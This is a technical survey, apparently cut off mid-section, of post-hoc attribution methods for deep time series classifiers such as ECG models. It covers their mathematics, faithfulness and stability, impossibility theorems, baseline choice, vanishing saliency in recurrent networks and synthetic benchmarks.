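# Post-hoc explanations of deep time series classifiers: instability, weak faithfulness and the case for interpretable models

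## What a post-hoc explanation of a time series classifier is

A time series classifier assigns a class to a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as a diagnosis to a heartbeat recording, or "sound" or "faulty" to an engine's sensor log. Many of these classifiers are deep neural networks, whose decisions depend on too many learned weights for anyone to read the reasons from them. Post-hoc explanation methods try to explain individual decisions of a network after it has been trained. They usually give each moment in the recording a score, and high scores are meant to mark the moments that mattered to the decision.

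Researchers disagree about how far to trust such explanations. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a surprising amount arises because researchers use one name for methods that address different questions, and because the meaning of words like "robust" varies between papers.

### The classifier and its input

Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, define a time series as an ordered set of real-valued observations, or time steps. If each observation holds several values, the series has several channels. In an electrocardiogram (ECG), for example, electrodes on the skin record the heart's electrical activity, and each lead, or view of that activity, is one channel. A recording with twelve leads and 5,000 time steps is a table of 60,000 numbers. The classifier turns the whole table into one score per class, and a final softmax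 step converts those scores into probabilities that add up to one.

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognize right bundle branch block, a condition in which the electrical impulse reaches the right side of the heart late. They used four methods to explain one network's decision about one patient's recording, and got four very different pictures of which parts of ECG leads V1 and V2 had influenced it. One showed a compact region of high scores, while another showed scattered scores with no clear region.

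Three families of network are common in this literature, and Turbé and colleagues used one network from each. A recurrent network processes the series one time step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step, and the bidirectional version makes a second pass through the series from end to start.

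A convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis. Each filter produces a feature map, a new series whose values are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to those maps, so they respond to longer stretches of the recording. Pooling layers between them shrink the maps by replacing neighboring values with their average or maximum.

A transformer computes, for each time step, a weighted average over all the others, with weights that depend on the content of the series. This operation, called attention, lets the first heartbeat in a recording affect how the model processes the last one within a single layer, whereas a recurrent network would need thousands of updates.

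### How the standard methods work

Theissler and colleagues describe a post-hoc explainer as a function, separate from the classifier, that takes the classifier and some data and returns reasons. The explainers relevant here are local, which means they explain one decision about one series. They usually produce an attribution map, which gives a score $\phi_i$ to every input $i$, where an input is one channel at one time step. Most of these methods come from image classification, and their explanations are harder to check on time series. Theissler and colleagues point out that anyone can check an explanation that marks a rooster's comb, but a person without domain knowledge often can't interpret a time series.

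The cheapest map is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight measures how much its input counts. A deep network isn't linear, but near any particular input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

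$$\phi_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A large derivative means a tiny change to this input would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

The weakness of the gradient shows up on flat ground. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose score climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the score depends on nothing else. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "no information", and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

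$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well enough.

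The analyst has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image classifiers. Analysts of time series tend to use zeros or an average series, but neither is obviously neutral. For example, a stretch of zeros in an ECG can look like a stopped heart.

Occlusion skips derivatives altogether. It replaces a part $S$ of the series with baseline values and records how far the score falls:

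$$\phi_S = f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow x'})$$

The idea is easy to grasp and works with any classifier. However, the altered series may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and then it is unclear what the fall in the score measures.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the inputs in the set $S$ keep their true values and baseline values replace the rest. With $n$ inputs in the full set $N$, input $i$ receives

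$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The bracket is the amount input $i$ adds to the score when it joins a given set of inputs. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly this set precedes $i$ when the inputs arrive in random order, so the formula averages that amount over all orders. SHAP, the method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses this formula but replaces the single fixed baseline with the expected score given the known inputs.

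An exact calculation must cover every subset, and 60,000 ECG values have $2^{60000}$ of them. Software therefore samples subsets or treats each segment of consecutive time steps as one player. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight segmentation algorithms. The number of segments affected explanation quality more than the algorithm, and equal-length segments beat most of the more elaborate algorithms.

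LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small linear model that imitates the classifier in the neighborhood of one input. For a time series, as *s-LIME* (2022) describes the procedure, it first cuts the series into fragments of fixed size. It then draws random masks $z$, lists of ones and zeros that keep some segments and switch the others off. Every time step $i$ in segment $j$ takes the value

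$$x_z[i] = z_j\, x[i] + (1 - z_j)\, x'[i]$$

with $x'$ usually zero. The classifier scores all these altered series, and a weighted regression finds the coefficients $\phi_j$ that best reproduce the scores:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_z \pi(z) \Big( f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_j \phi_j z_j \Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for masks that leave more of the series intact, and the penalty $\Omega$ keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of $\pi$, with no penalty, makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values, and they named that version Kernel SHAP.

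Segments of a photograph often correspond to objects, but *TS-MULE* (2021), an adaptation of LIME to forecasting, notes that time series are hard to segment without domain knowledge, and sometimes even with it.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks and looks at the last convolutional layer instead of the input. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for images. With a single time axis, where feature map $k$ has the value $A^k_t$ at position $t$ and there are $Z$ positions, their two formulas become

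$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_t}, \qquad L_t = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_t\Big)$$

The first step averages the gradient over time to get one weight per feature map. The second adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values to keep only evidence for the class. The result is as coarse as the layer it comes from (14 by 14 cells in the image networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used), so software has to stretch it to the length of the input. If the network's filters mix the channels from the first layer on, the map also has no separate scores for the leads of an ECG.

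Every method also requires choosing which of the network's outputs to use as $f$. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score, because a network can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. Turbé and colleagues used the probability, partly because other researchers had argued that raw scores are uninformative about how the network tells the classes apart. Maps from two papers may therefore explain different outputs.

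### Four answers to one small problem

Suppose a model takes two values and outputs the larger one as its score, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, as a max-pooling layer does. The score is 1 for the input (1, 0.9) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Arithmetic | Attribution | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $x_1$ is the larger, so the slope is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ | (1, 0) | How fast does the score move if one value changes slightly? |
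| Integrated Gradients | $x_1$ is the larger all along the path: 1 × 1 and 0.9 × 0 | (1, 0) | Whose growth drives the score as both values rise from zero in proportion? |
| Occlusion | 1 − max(0, 0.9) and 1 − max(1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | How far does the score fall if this value alone goes to zero? |
| Shapley values | $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if second; $x_2$ adds 0.9 if first and 0 if second | (0.55, 0.45) | How much does each value add, averaged over both orders of arrival? |

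(The maximum has a kink where the two values tie, but the path touches a tie only at its starting point, which contributes nothing to the integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that attributions for networks with such kinks coincide with those for smooth approximations of the same networks.)

All four rows are correct, but they measure different things, so three methods give the second value no credit and the fourth gives it almost half. Occlusion's total is only 0.1 because removing the 1 still leaves the 0.9. The same thing could happen with an ECG in which the telltale shape recurs in every beat. If the network needs to find the shape only once, removing any single beat barely changes the score, and occlusion would assign little importance to each beat.

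LIME's coefficients on this problem depend on how it weights the masks. The four possible masks give scores of 0, 1, 0.9 and 1, which no linear rule fits exactly. With equal weights and no penalty, the best coefficients are 0.55 and 0.45, the same as the Shapley values. If each switched-off value halves a mask's weight, they are 0.4 and 0.3. As the weighting concentrates further on the intact input, they approach 0.1 and 0, the values occlusion gives.

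The choice of baseline can also change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example of the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to $x_2$ when the baseline is (1, 0), because only $x_2$ differs between the baseline and the input. They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline.

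Lundberg and Lee asked people to split the credit in a version of the maximum problem. Three men get 5, 4 and 0 questions right on a quiz and earn five dollars between them, based on the best score. Shapley values divide the money into 3, 2 and 0, and the participants' own allocations agreed with Shapley values much better than with the rival methods. Sundararajan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also disagree about the smaller of two values, and they called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. That seems right. The quiz study is evidence about how people like to share winnings, and it can't be used to predict what happens if a sensor fails.

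Not every disagreement can be explained this way. In the ECG example, Kernel SHAP produced the scattered map and Shapley value sampling produced the compact one, although both estimate Shapley values. If they used the same baseline and divided the series into inputs the same way, they were estimating the same values, and the gap between their maps is estimation error in at least one of them.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

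*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which papers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's decision process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. The paper is about NLP models, but the distinction does not depend on the input being text.

Turbé and colleagues report that the compact ECG map marked a feature that cardiologists use to diagnose right bundle branch block. This makes the map plausible but not necessarily faithful, because the network could have reached the right diagnosis from something a cardiologist would ignore. The map also suggested that the network relied almost entirely on one lead, although doctors have criteria that use others. If that is true, it is the most useful information in the map, even though a cardiologist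 might find it unconvincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation would be false.

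Nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" directly and compare an explanation with it, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the tests in use. The first is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, and so should get the same explanations. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs call for similar explanations. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. This third assumption underlies the deletion test, which replaces the highest-scored parts of a series and measures how far the model's output or accuracy falls. All three assumptions can fail. Jacovi and Goldberg also think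 it pointless to ask whether a method is faithful, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and would rather ask how faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. For small changes to the input, Sarpong and Commey give the standard measure, max-sensitivity: the largest distance between the map for $x$ and the map for any input within a radius $r$ of it,

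$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \| \phi(y) - \phi(x) \|$$

An explainer that returned the same map for every recording would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, even though its maps would contain no information about the network. And if a network's reliance on its inputs does change abruptly, a faithful map must do the same.

The two-value model shows this on a small scale. Raising the second value from 0.9 to 1.01 raises the score by only 0.01 but flips the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The Shapley values change only slightly, from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.5, 0.51). The gradient gives the correct slope both times, but it counts as unfaithful if we assume that similar inputs and outputs call for similar explanations. An unstable map is therefore a reason for suspicion, but finding out whether the explainer or the network is at fault takes further work.

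What we can conclude from an unstable explanation depends on what the experimenter changed. One option is to add a little noise to the input. Another is to move the window, which is the segment cut from a sensor's continuous stream. Cutting half a second later leaves the heartbeats as they were but shifts their positions in the window. Both changes alter what the network receives, so the instability can come from an erratic network as easily as from an erratic explainer.

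Changing only the explainer is a cleaner test, because the network and the series stay fixed and any change in the map comes from the explanation method. LIME draws its masks at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in that procedure that users should not overlook. The explainer's settings can also change the map. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) describes an experiment that kept one test series fixed on each of four datasets and changed only the background set (the sample of series that supplies the replacement values) ten times. Kernel SHAP's maps varied the most.

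The training seed sets a network's random starting weights, so training with a new seed produces a different network. Seed agreement is the similarity between the explanations of networks trained on the same data with different seeds. These networks may reach the same accuracy through different computations. If they do, faithful explanations of them should also differ, so low seed agreement is evidence against the explainer only if there is some reason to think the networks compute the same thing.

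Papers use "robustness" for nearly all of this. *GroupSegment-SHAP* uses the word as the heading for its experiment with background sets. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, while Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM robust to adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network. Jacovi and Goldberg list the term among the many that authors have used for something close to faithfulness. A claim that an explanation is robust or stable therefore means little unless the paper states what changed.

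The alternative to post-hoc methods is a classifier that is interpretable by design, meaning that its explanation is part of the computation that produces its prediction. In a decision tree, for example, the explanation is the sequence of tests that leads to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model interpretable by design is only a claim until someone verifies it with the same faithfulness tests used for post-hoc methods.

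## Mathematical results on what attributions can and cannot tell

High scores from Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, provably do not guarantee in general that a classifier's output would change if the highlighted part of the input changed slightly. A cardiologist who sees high scores on one stretch of an ECG may well assume that they do. The plain gradient is better suited to judging the effect of small changes, but it has other weaknesses, and the usual remedy for them requires choosing a baseline.

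### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model's score changes when one input moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. The user might ask whether the score rises or falls, or whether it changes at all, and must choose between two possible answers using only the attribution.

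Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the sum property of Integrated Gradients from the previous section, extended from one baseline to the average over several:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mu}\, f(x')$$

For Integrated Gradients, the baseline distribution $\mu$ is usually a single series, and for SHAP it is usually the training data. If a model's score is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, linearity requires the attribution of input $j$ to be the same as if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. The gradient and LIME are generally not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

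The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, there must be room to move the input by $\delta$ in either direction, and at least part of the baseline distribution must lie farther than that from the input. Second, the model class must contain models that behave in the way the user is asking about near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, can represent any piecewise linear function, so Bilodeau and colleagues regard the second assumption as mild for neural networks.

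Now take any rule that turns an attribution into a verdict between behavior A and behavior B. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with behavior A, that it answers A. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with behavior B, that it answers B. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both measures, and always answering B scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so both strategies reach this limit. No rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better result.

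For example, suppose the input is a single time step with value 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$ but does not constrain the slope of $f$ at 1.

| Score $f(x)$ | Attribution at $x = 1$ | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - \lvert 2x - 1 \rvert$ | 0 | −2 |
| $\min(1, 2x)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(4x, 3 - 2x)$ | 1 | −2 |

In the top row, the score rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Integrated Gradients adds up a slope of 2 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second, so the attribution is 0 even though the score is falling steeply at the input. The attribution is 1 for each of the other three models, but a small increase in the input leaves the score unchanged in one, raises it in another and lowers it in the last.

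The general proof works the same way. It keeps the chosen behavior near the input, adds a linear piece on the baseline's side, and sets the slope of that piece to give the attribution any desired value. Linearity extends the construction to many time steps, because when a model sums functions of single time steps, each step's attribution is the one its own function gives. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the kind of inference this result puts in doubt, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

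The theorem concerns the worst case, but the same problem also arises in models that are not contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. With $n = 2$ and a baseline that is 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability, the attribution at $x = 1$ is $0.19a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ lies between 0.5 and about 5.3, which happens for 31% of the models.

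The gradient does better on this question because it is the slope at the input. If the change is small enough, the gradient gives the right direction whenever it isn't zero. How small the change has to be depends on the network.

### Kinks and saturation

A network of ReLU units divides its input space into regions. Inside each region the network is a linear function, so its gradient is constant. At a boundary between regions the output is continuous, but the gradient can jump.

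The "larger of two values" model from the previous section has one such boundary, where the two values tie, which is why its gradient flipped when the second value overtook the first. The gradient can flip even if the score stays the same. For example, the score is 1 at both (1, 0.9) and (0.95, 1), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline flips in the same way, because its path from zero to each point stays on one side of the boundary.

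Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, give a formula for how far an input can move before it might meet a kink. Let $z_j$ be the value that enters hidden unit $j$. The unit switches on or off where $z_j = 0$, and the distance to the nearest such switch is

$$\min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j \rVert_2}$$

The larger of two values equals $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, which has a single unit with $z = x_1 - x_2$. At (1, 0.9) the formula gives $0.1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.07. A real network has thousands of units, and the nearest switch may be very close. The gradient can stay the same across a switch, so the formula gives a lower bound on the distance to a change in gradient. Lee and colleagues propose a training method that pushes the switches away from the data, but it produces a different network, so it doesn't help explain an existing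 one. Standard LSTMs use smooth functions and have no kinks, but their gradients can still change quickly.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) defines saturation, the flat-ground problem from the previous section, as near-zero gradients despite strong influence. For example, $\tanh(3x)$ has a slope of about 0.03 at $x = 1$, yet setting $x$ to zero lowers the score from 0.995 to 0. The slope measures the effect of a small change in the input, while the drop measures the effect of removing it, so whether the gradient misleads depends on which effect the user wants to know.

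The output being explained can saturate too. In a two-class network, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the class scores. At $p = 0.99$, that factor is about 0.01. It scales the whole map equally, so the ranking of the time steps doesn't change, but it makes little sense to compare the strength of maps from confident and unconfident predictions.

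In the tanh example, Integrated Gradients returns 0.995 because it averages gradients along the path. In the impossibility theorem, this same averaging hides the slope at the input.

### Vanishing saliency in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network without attention, an early input reaches the final score only through a chain of hidden states. With $h_t$ for the hidden state at time step $t$ and $T$ for the last step, the chain rule gives

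$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\, J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

The gradient for an input contains a product with one factor for every step between that input and the end of the series. If the factors are mostly smaller than one, the gradient shrinks toward the start of the series. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) call this vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They derived an approximate factor for the LSTM, in which the remaining gradient depends on the forget gate, the learned control over how much old memory the network keeps.

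Their approximation probably overstates the decay. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) explains that the LSTM's memory stores information directly and makes it easier for gradients to travel back. The gradient on that path is shrunk mostly by the forget gate, and if the gate's value is 0.99 at each step, about 61% of the gradient remains after 49 steps. How much the gradient vanishes therefore depends on the trained gates, and in some LSTMs it may hardly shrink.

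A faded gradient can also be exactly right. Consider the linear recursion

$$h(t) = 0.9\,h(t-1) + x(t)$$

with 50 inputs and the final state as the score. The first input has a gradient of $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.006. This is faithful, because changing the first input by 1 changes the score by only 0.006, and so does removing an input of that size. The model has nearly forgotten it. With 1.1 in place of 0.9, the first input would have a gradient of about 107, and a map that highlighted the start of the series would be equally faithful.

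The same products appear in training. Pascanu (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, counts vanishing and exploding gradients among the main reasons recurrent networks are hard to train. A network whose gradients vanish during training may never learn to use early inputs, in which case an attribution map that is blank over those inputs is correct.

The experiments by Ismail and colleagues seem to include both situations. When the informative points came at the start of an artificial series, an LSTM classified only 53.4% of the series correctly, about as well as guessing between the two classes. It had evidently not learned to use those points. When they came in the middle, accuracy was 98.6%, so the network must have used them, but the overlap between its map and the informative points was 0.000. (The overlap measure compares the sizes of the scores as well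 as their positions, so tiny scores in the right places would also do badly.)

A vanished gradient misleads when the network has stored an early input in a saturated state. Consider

$$h(t) = \tanh\big(3h(t-1) + 3x(t)\big)$$

starting from zero, with an input of 1 at the first step and zeros at the other 49. The state jumps to about 0.995 and stays there, because $\tanh(3 \times 0.995)$ is again about 0.995. If the first input were 0, the state would remain at 0 to the end. The entire score therefore depends on the first input. But each later step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03, and after 49 steps the result is so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero.

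Occlusion correctly finds a drop of 0.995 in this case. Integrated Gradients should also return 0.995, but almost all of the change in the score happens extremely close to the baseline, where a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points is too coarse to measure it accurately. The attributions then don't add up to the total change, which analysts can check.

Ismail and colleagues' own solution was to change the network so that each LSTM cell can attend to all the inputs so far, which gives the gradient a short route back to the early ones.

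### The choice of baseline

With a zero baseline, the usual choice for time series according to *TIMING* (2025), the formula for Integrated Gradients becomes

$$\phi_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

so each attribution is the input's own value times an average slope. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that this product gives more weight to values far from the baseline. If the main spike of a heartbeat is ten times as high as the small P wave before it, equal average slopes give the spike ten times the score.

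At the other extreme, values at or near zero do not show up in the map when the baseline is zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes this for dark objects in photographs, but it may matter more for heartbeats, since an absent P wave can be a sign of disease. Let $x$ be the height of the P wave relative to normal, and suppose a model's score for "P wave missing" is $1 - x$. A recording without the wave has $x = 0$ and scores 1. Its attribution is 0 with a zero baseline, because the input equals the baseline, but 1 with a normal heartbeat ($x' = 1$) as the baseline.

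Zero can have a meaning in other measurements too. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024), a paper on particle physics, gives the example of a rotation angle, where zero is one specific orientation. Some other quantities in such data can't be zero. Rescaling each channel to an average of zero only turns the zero baseline into an average baseline, and according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, the average state of a system may never occur. For example, the average of many ECG recordings that start at different points in the heartbeat is close to a flat line.

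Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline has a score near zero, so that the attributions explain the score itself. The zero baseline in the P wave example fails this check because its score is 1. A baseline that passes can still be a poor choice. For example, a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed perturbation can have a score of zero for "elephant", but the perturbation may leave artifacts in the attribution map.

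Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, reject the zero baseline because no physiological condition produces an ECG with every sample at zero. They use a resting ECG instead, since cardiologists already compare recordings with one. The two recordings usually start at different points in the heartbeat, and this mismatch creates attributions unrelated to the heart's condition. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting ECG by up to one heartbeat until it matches the recording as closely as possible. This looks like an improvement, but a shift can't correct for a difference in heart rate. Their classifier recognizes physical exertion, which makes the heart beat faster, so beats that line up at one point may drift apart later in the segment. Halfway along the path from the resting ECG to the recording,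 the network also receives a blend of two heartbeats that may not resemble anything in its training data.

Another option is to try several baselines. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, ran Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros and with one of random noise that had the same mean and variance as the training data. Zeros represent the absence of a signal, while the noise keeps the signal's overall statistics but destroys its patterns in time. If the two maps differ, both can still be right, as in the earlier example of the product $x_1 x_2$, so a map is hard to interpret if its baseline isn't reported.

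### What the theorems leave open

None of these results proves that the map for a particular trained network is wrong. The impossibility theorem relies on networks that could exist, but training may never produce the ones for which the inference fails. If a network is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, Integrated Gradients returns the slope times the distance from the baseline, and the user can recover the slope. The theorem also doesn't apply when the user asks about a change as large as the one from the input to the baseline. With a single input, $f(x) - f(x')$ is exactly the effect of replacing the input with the baseline.

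Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the training process might help in practice, and they tested this. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed individual inputs by up to 10% of their range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases, both at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying the inputs with the largest effects. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although none of the datasets were time series.

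Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what a user must know about a model for an explanation to be useful. They start with the set of all functions the model could be, given what the user already knows. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where a set's complexity is how well its functions can fit random labels.

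If the user knows only that the model is differentiable and its scores are bounded, the gradient at one input is not informative, because any other function of this kind can be altered in a tiny neighborhood of that input to have the same gradient there without changing its values at the rest of the data. Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't make the gradient informative, but also limiting how quickly the gradient can change does. SHAP is informative for decision trees only if their depth is limited.

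Günther and colleagues conclude that current post-hoc explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability. That seems too strong for the gradient, which is still the model's true slope at the input. Their definition measures what the user learns about the model's behavior at other inputs. But few people care only about one exact recording, so the result does limit how useful the gradient is.

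Günther and colleagues also proved that a gradient becomes informative if it is guaranteed to change slowly within some radius and the model's steepness is bounded. For a piecewise linear network, the distance formula from Lee and colleagues supplies such a guarantee, because the gradient is constant up to the nearest switch. Günther and colleagues did not settle the case of Integrated Gradients, which draws on a larger part of the input space.

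*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves another theorem, about networks that training does produce. When two inputs are strongly correlated, two equally good models trained from different random seeds may rely on them in opposite proportions. A ranking that puts one input above the other for both models must then be wrong about one of the models. So no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. Caraker et al. checked the proof by computer.

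Neighboring samples of an ECG are often almost identical, so the condition seems likely to hold for time series. Under the theorem, a ranking can still be faithful to the network it explains, but it can't be treated as a fact about the data. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over many trained models and reporting ties between inputs that the data can't separate.

### Asking the network directly

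Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the simple alternative of defining the question, then running the network on altered inputs and checking the outputs. Suppose someone wants to know whether raising one input by up to 0.05 can change the score by 0.01, and the score never moves by more than one unit per unit of input. Because the score can't jump, a change of 0.01 means that it also differs from its original value at every point less than 0.01 away on each side of the peak, or on one side if the peak is at the edge of the range. Three evenly spaced test values are enough to detect such a change.

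The number of evaluations needed for a grid search rises steeply with the number of inputs that vary together. Ten inputs with three values each give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. Bilodeau and colleagues sample at random instead and estimate that roughly 20,000 evaluations detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time. Their calculation doesn't account for peaks at the edge of the range, which random samples hit less often, so the grid is safer. Neither method could search all possible changes to an ECG with 60,000 values.

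The question therefore has to be narrow. "Would the diagnosis change if every P wave in this lead were up to 20% lower?" involves many time steps, but only one number varies, so a few evaluations cover the range. Guaranteeing the answer across the whole range still requires a limit on how steeply the score can change. Provable limits for deep networks are often very loose, so in practice a negative result may mean only that none of the tested versions changed the diagnosis.

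## Experiments on artificial series whose informative points are known

The informative points in real recordings are not known, but artificial data can provide an approximate reference for checking attribution maps. The experimenter generates random series, adds a class signal at chosen time steps and channels, trains a network until it classifies accurately, and then checks whether the maps highlight those points. Standard methods have often failed this test on series with many channels. However, the location of the signal doesn't establish which points the network uses, because a network can reach the right class without using all of the added signal, or by using something else as well.

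Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, presents a software package for building such tests. Every series has the form

$$x = n + f$$

where $n$ is a background such as random noise and $f$ is a class pattern that is zero outside a chosen window. The package records the window and compares the maps with it. One of its measures, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the window. Baer lists eight studies from 2020 to 2025 that used this design, each with its own code.

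### Right time steps, wrong channels

The earliest study on that list, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), is by the group that described vanishing saliency. They combined ten layouts of the class signal with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets. Each series was a table of 50 time steps by 50 channels. In most layouts, they raised the informative points by 1 in one class and lowered them by 1 in the other. These points could form a box in the middle of the table, a box that moved from series to series, or a thin strip covering only a few time steps or channels.

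They trained LSTMs, transformers, temporal convolutional networks (TCNs, convolutional networks built for long sequences) and the LSTM with added attention from their earlier paper. They compared the scores from ten attribution methods with randomly shuffled scores, and reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

To grade a map, they took the highest-scored points that together held a given percentage of its total score. Let $M$ be this marked set and $P$ the set of planted points. Then

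$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M \cap P} \phi_i}{\sum_{i \in M} \phi_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M \cap P} \phi_i}{\sum_{i \in P} \phi_i}$$

They repeated this for percentages from 0 to 100 and reported the areas under the resulting curves. Suppose 10 of the 50 channels are informative at some time step and a map gives all 50 the same high score. Its recall at that step is 1, because it marks every informative point, but its precision is 0.2.

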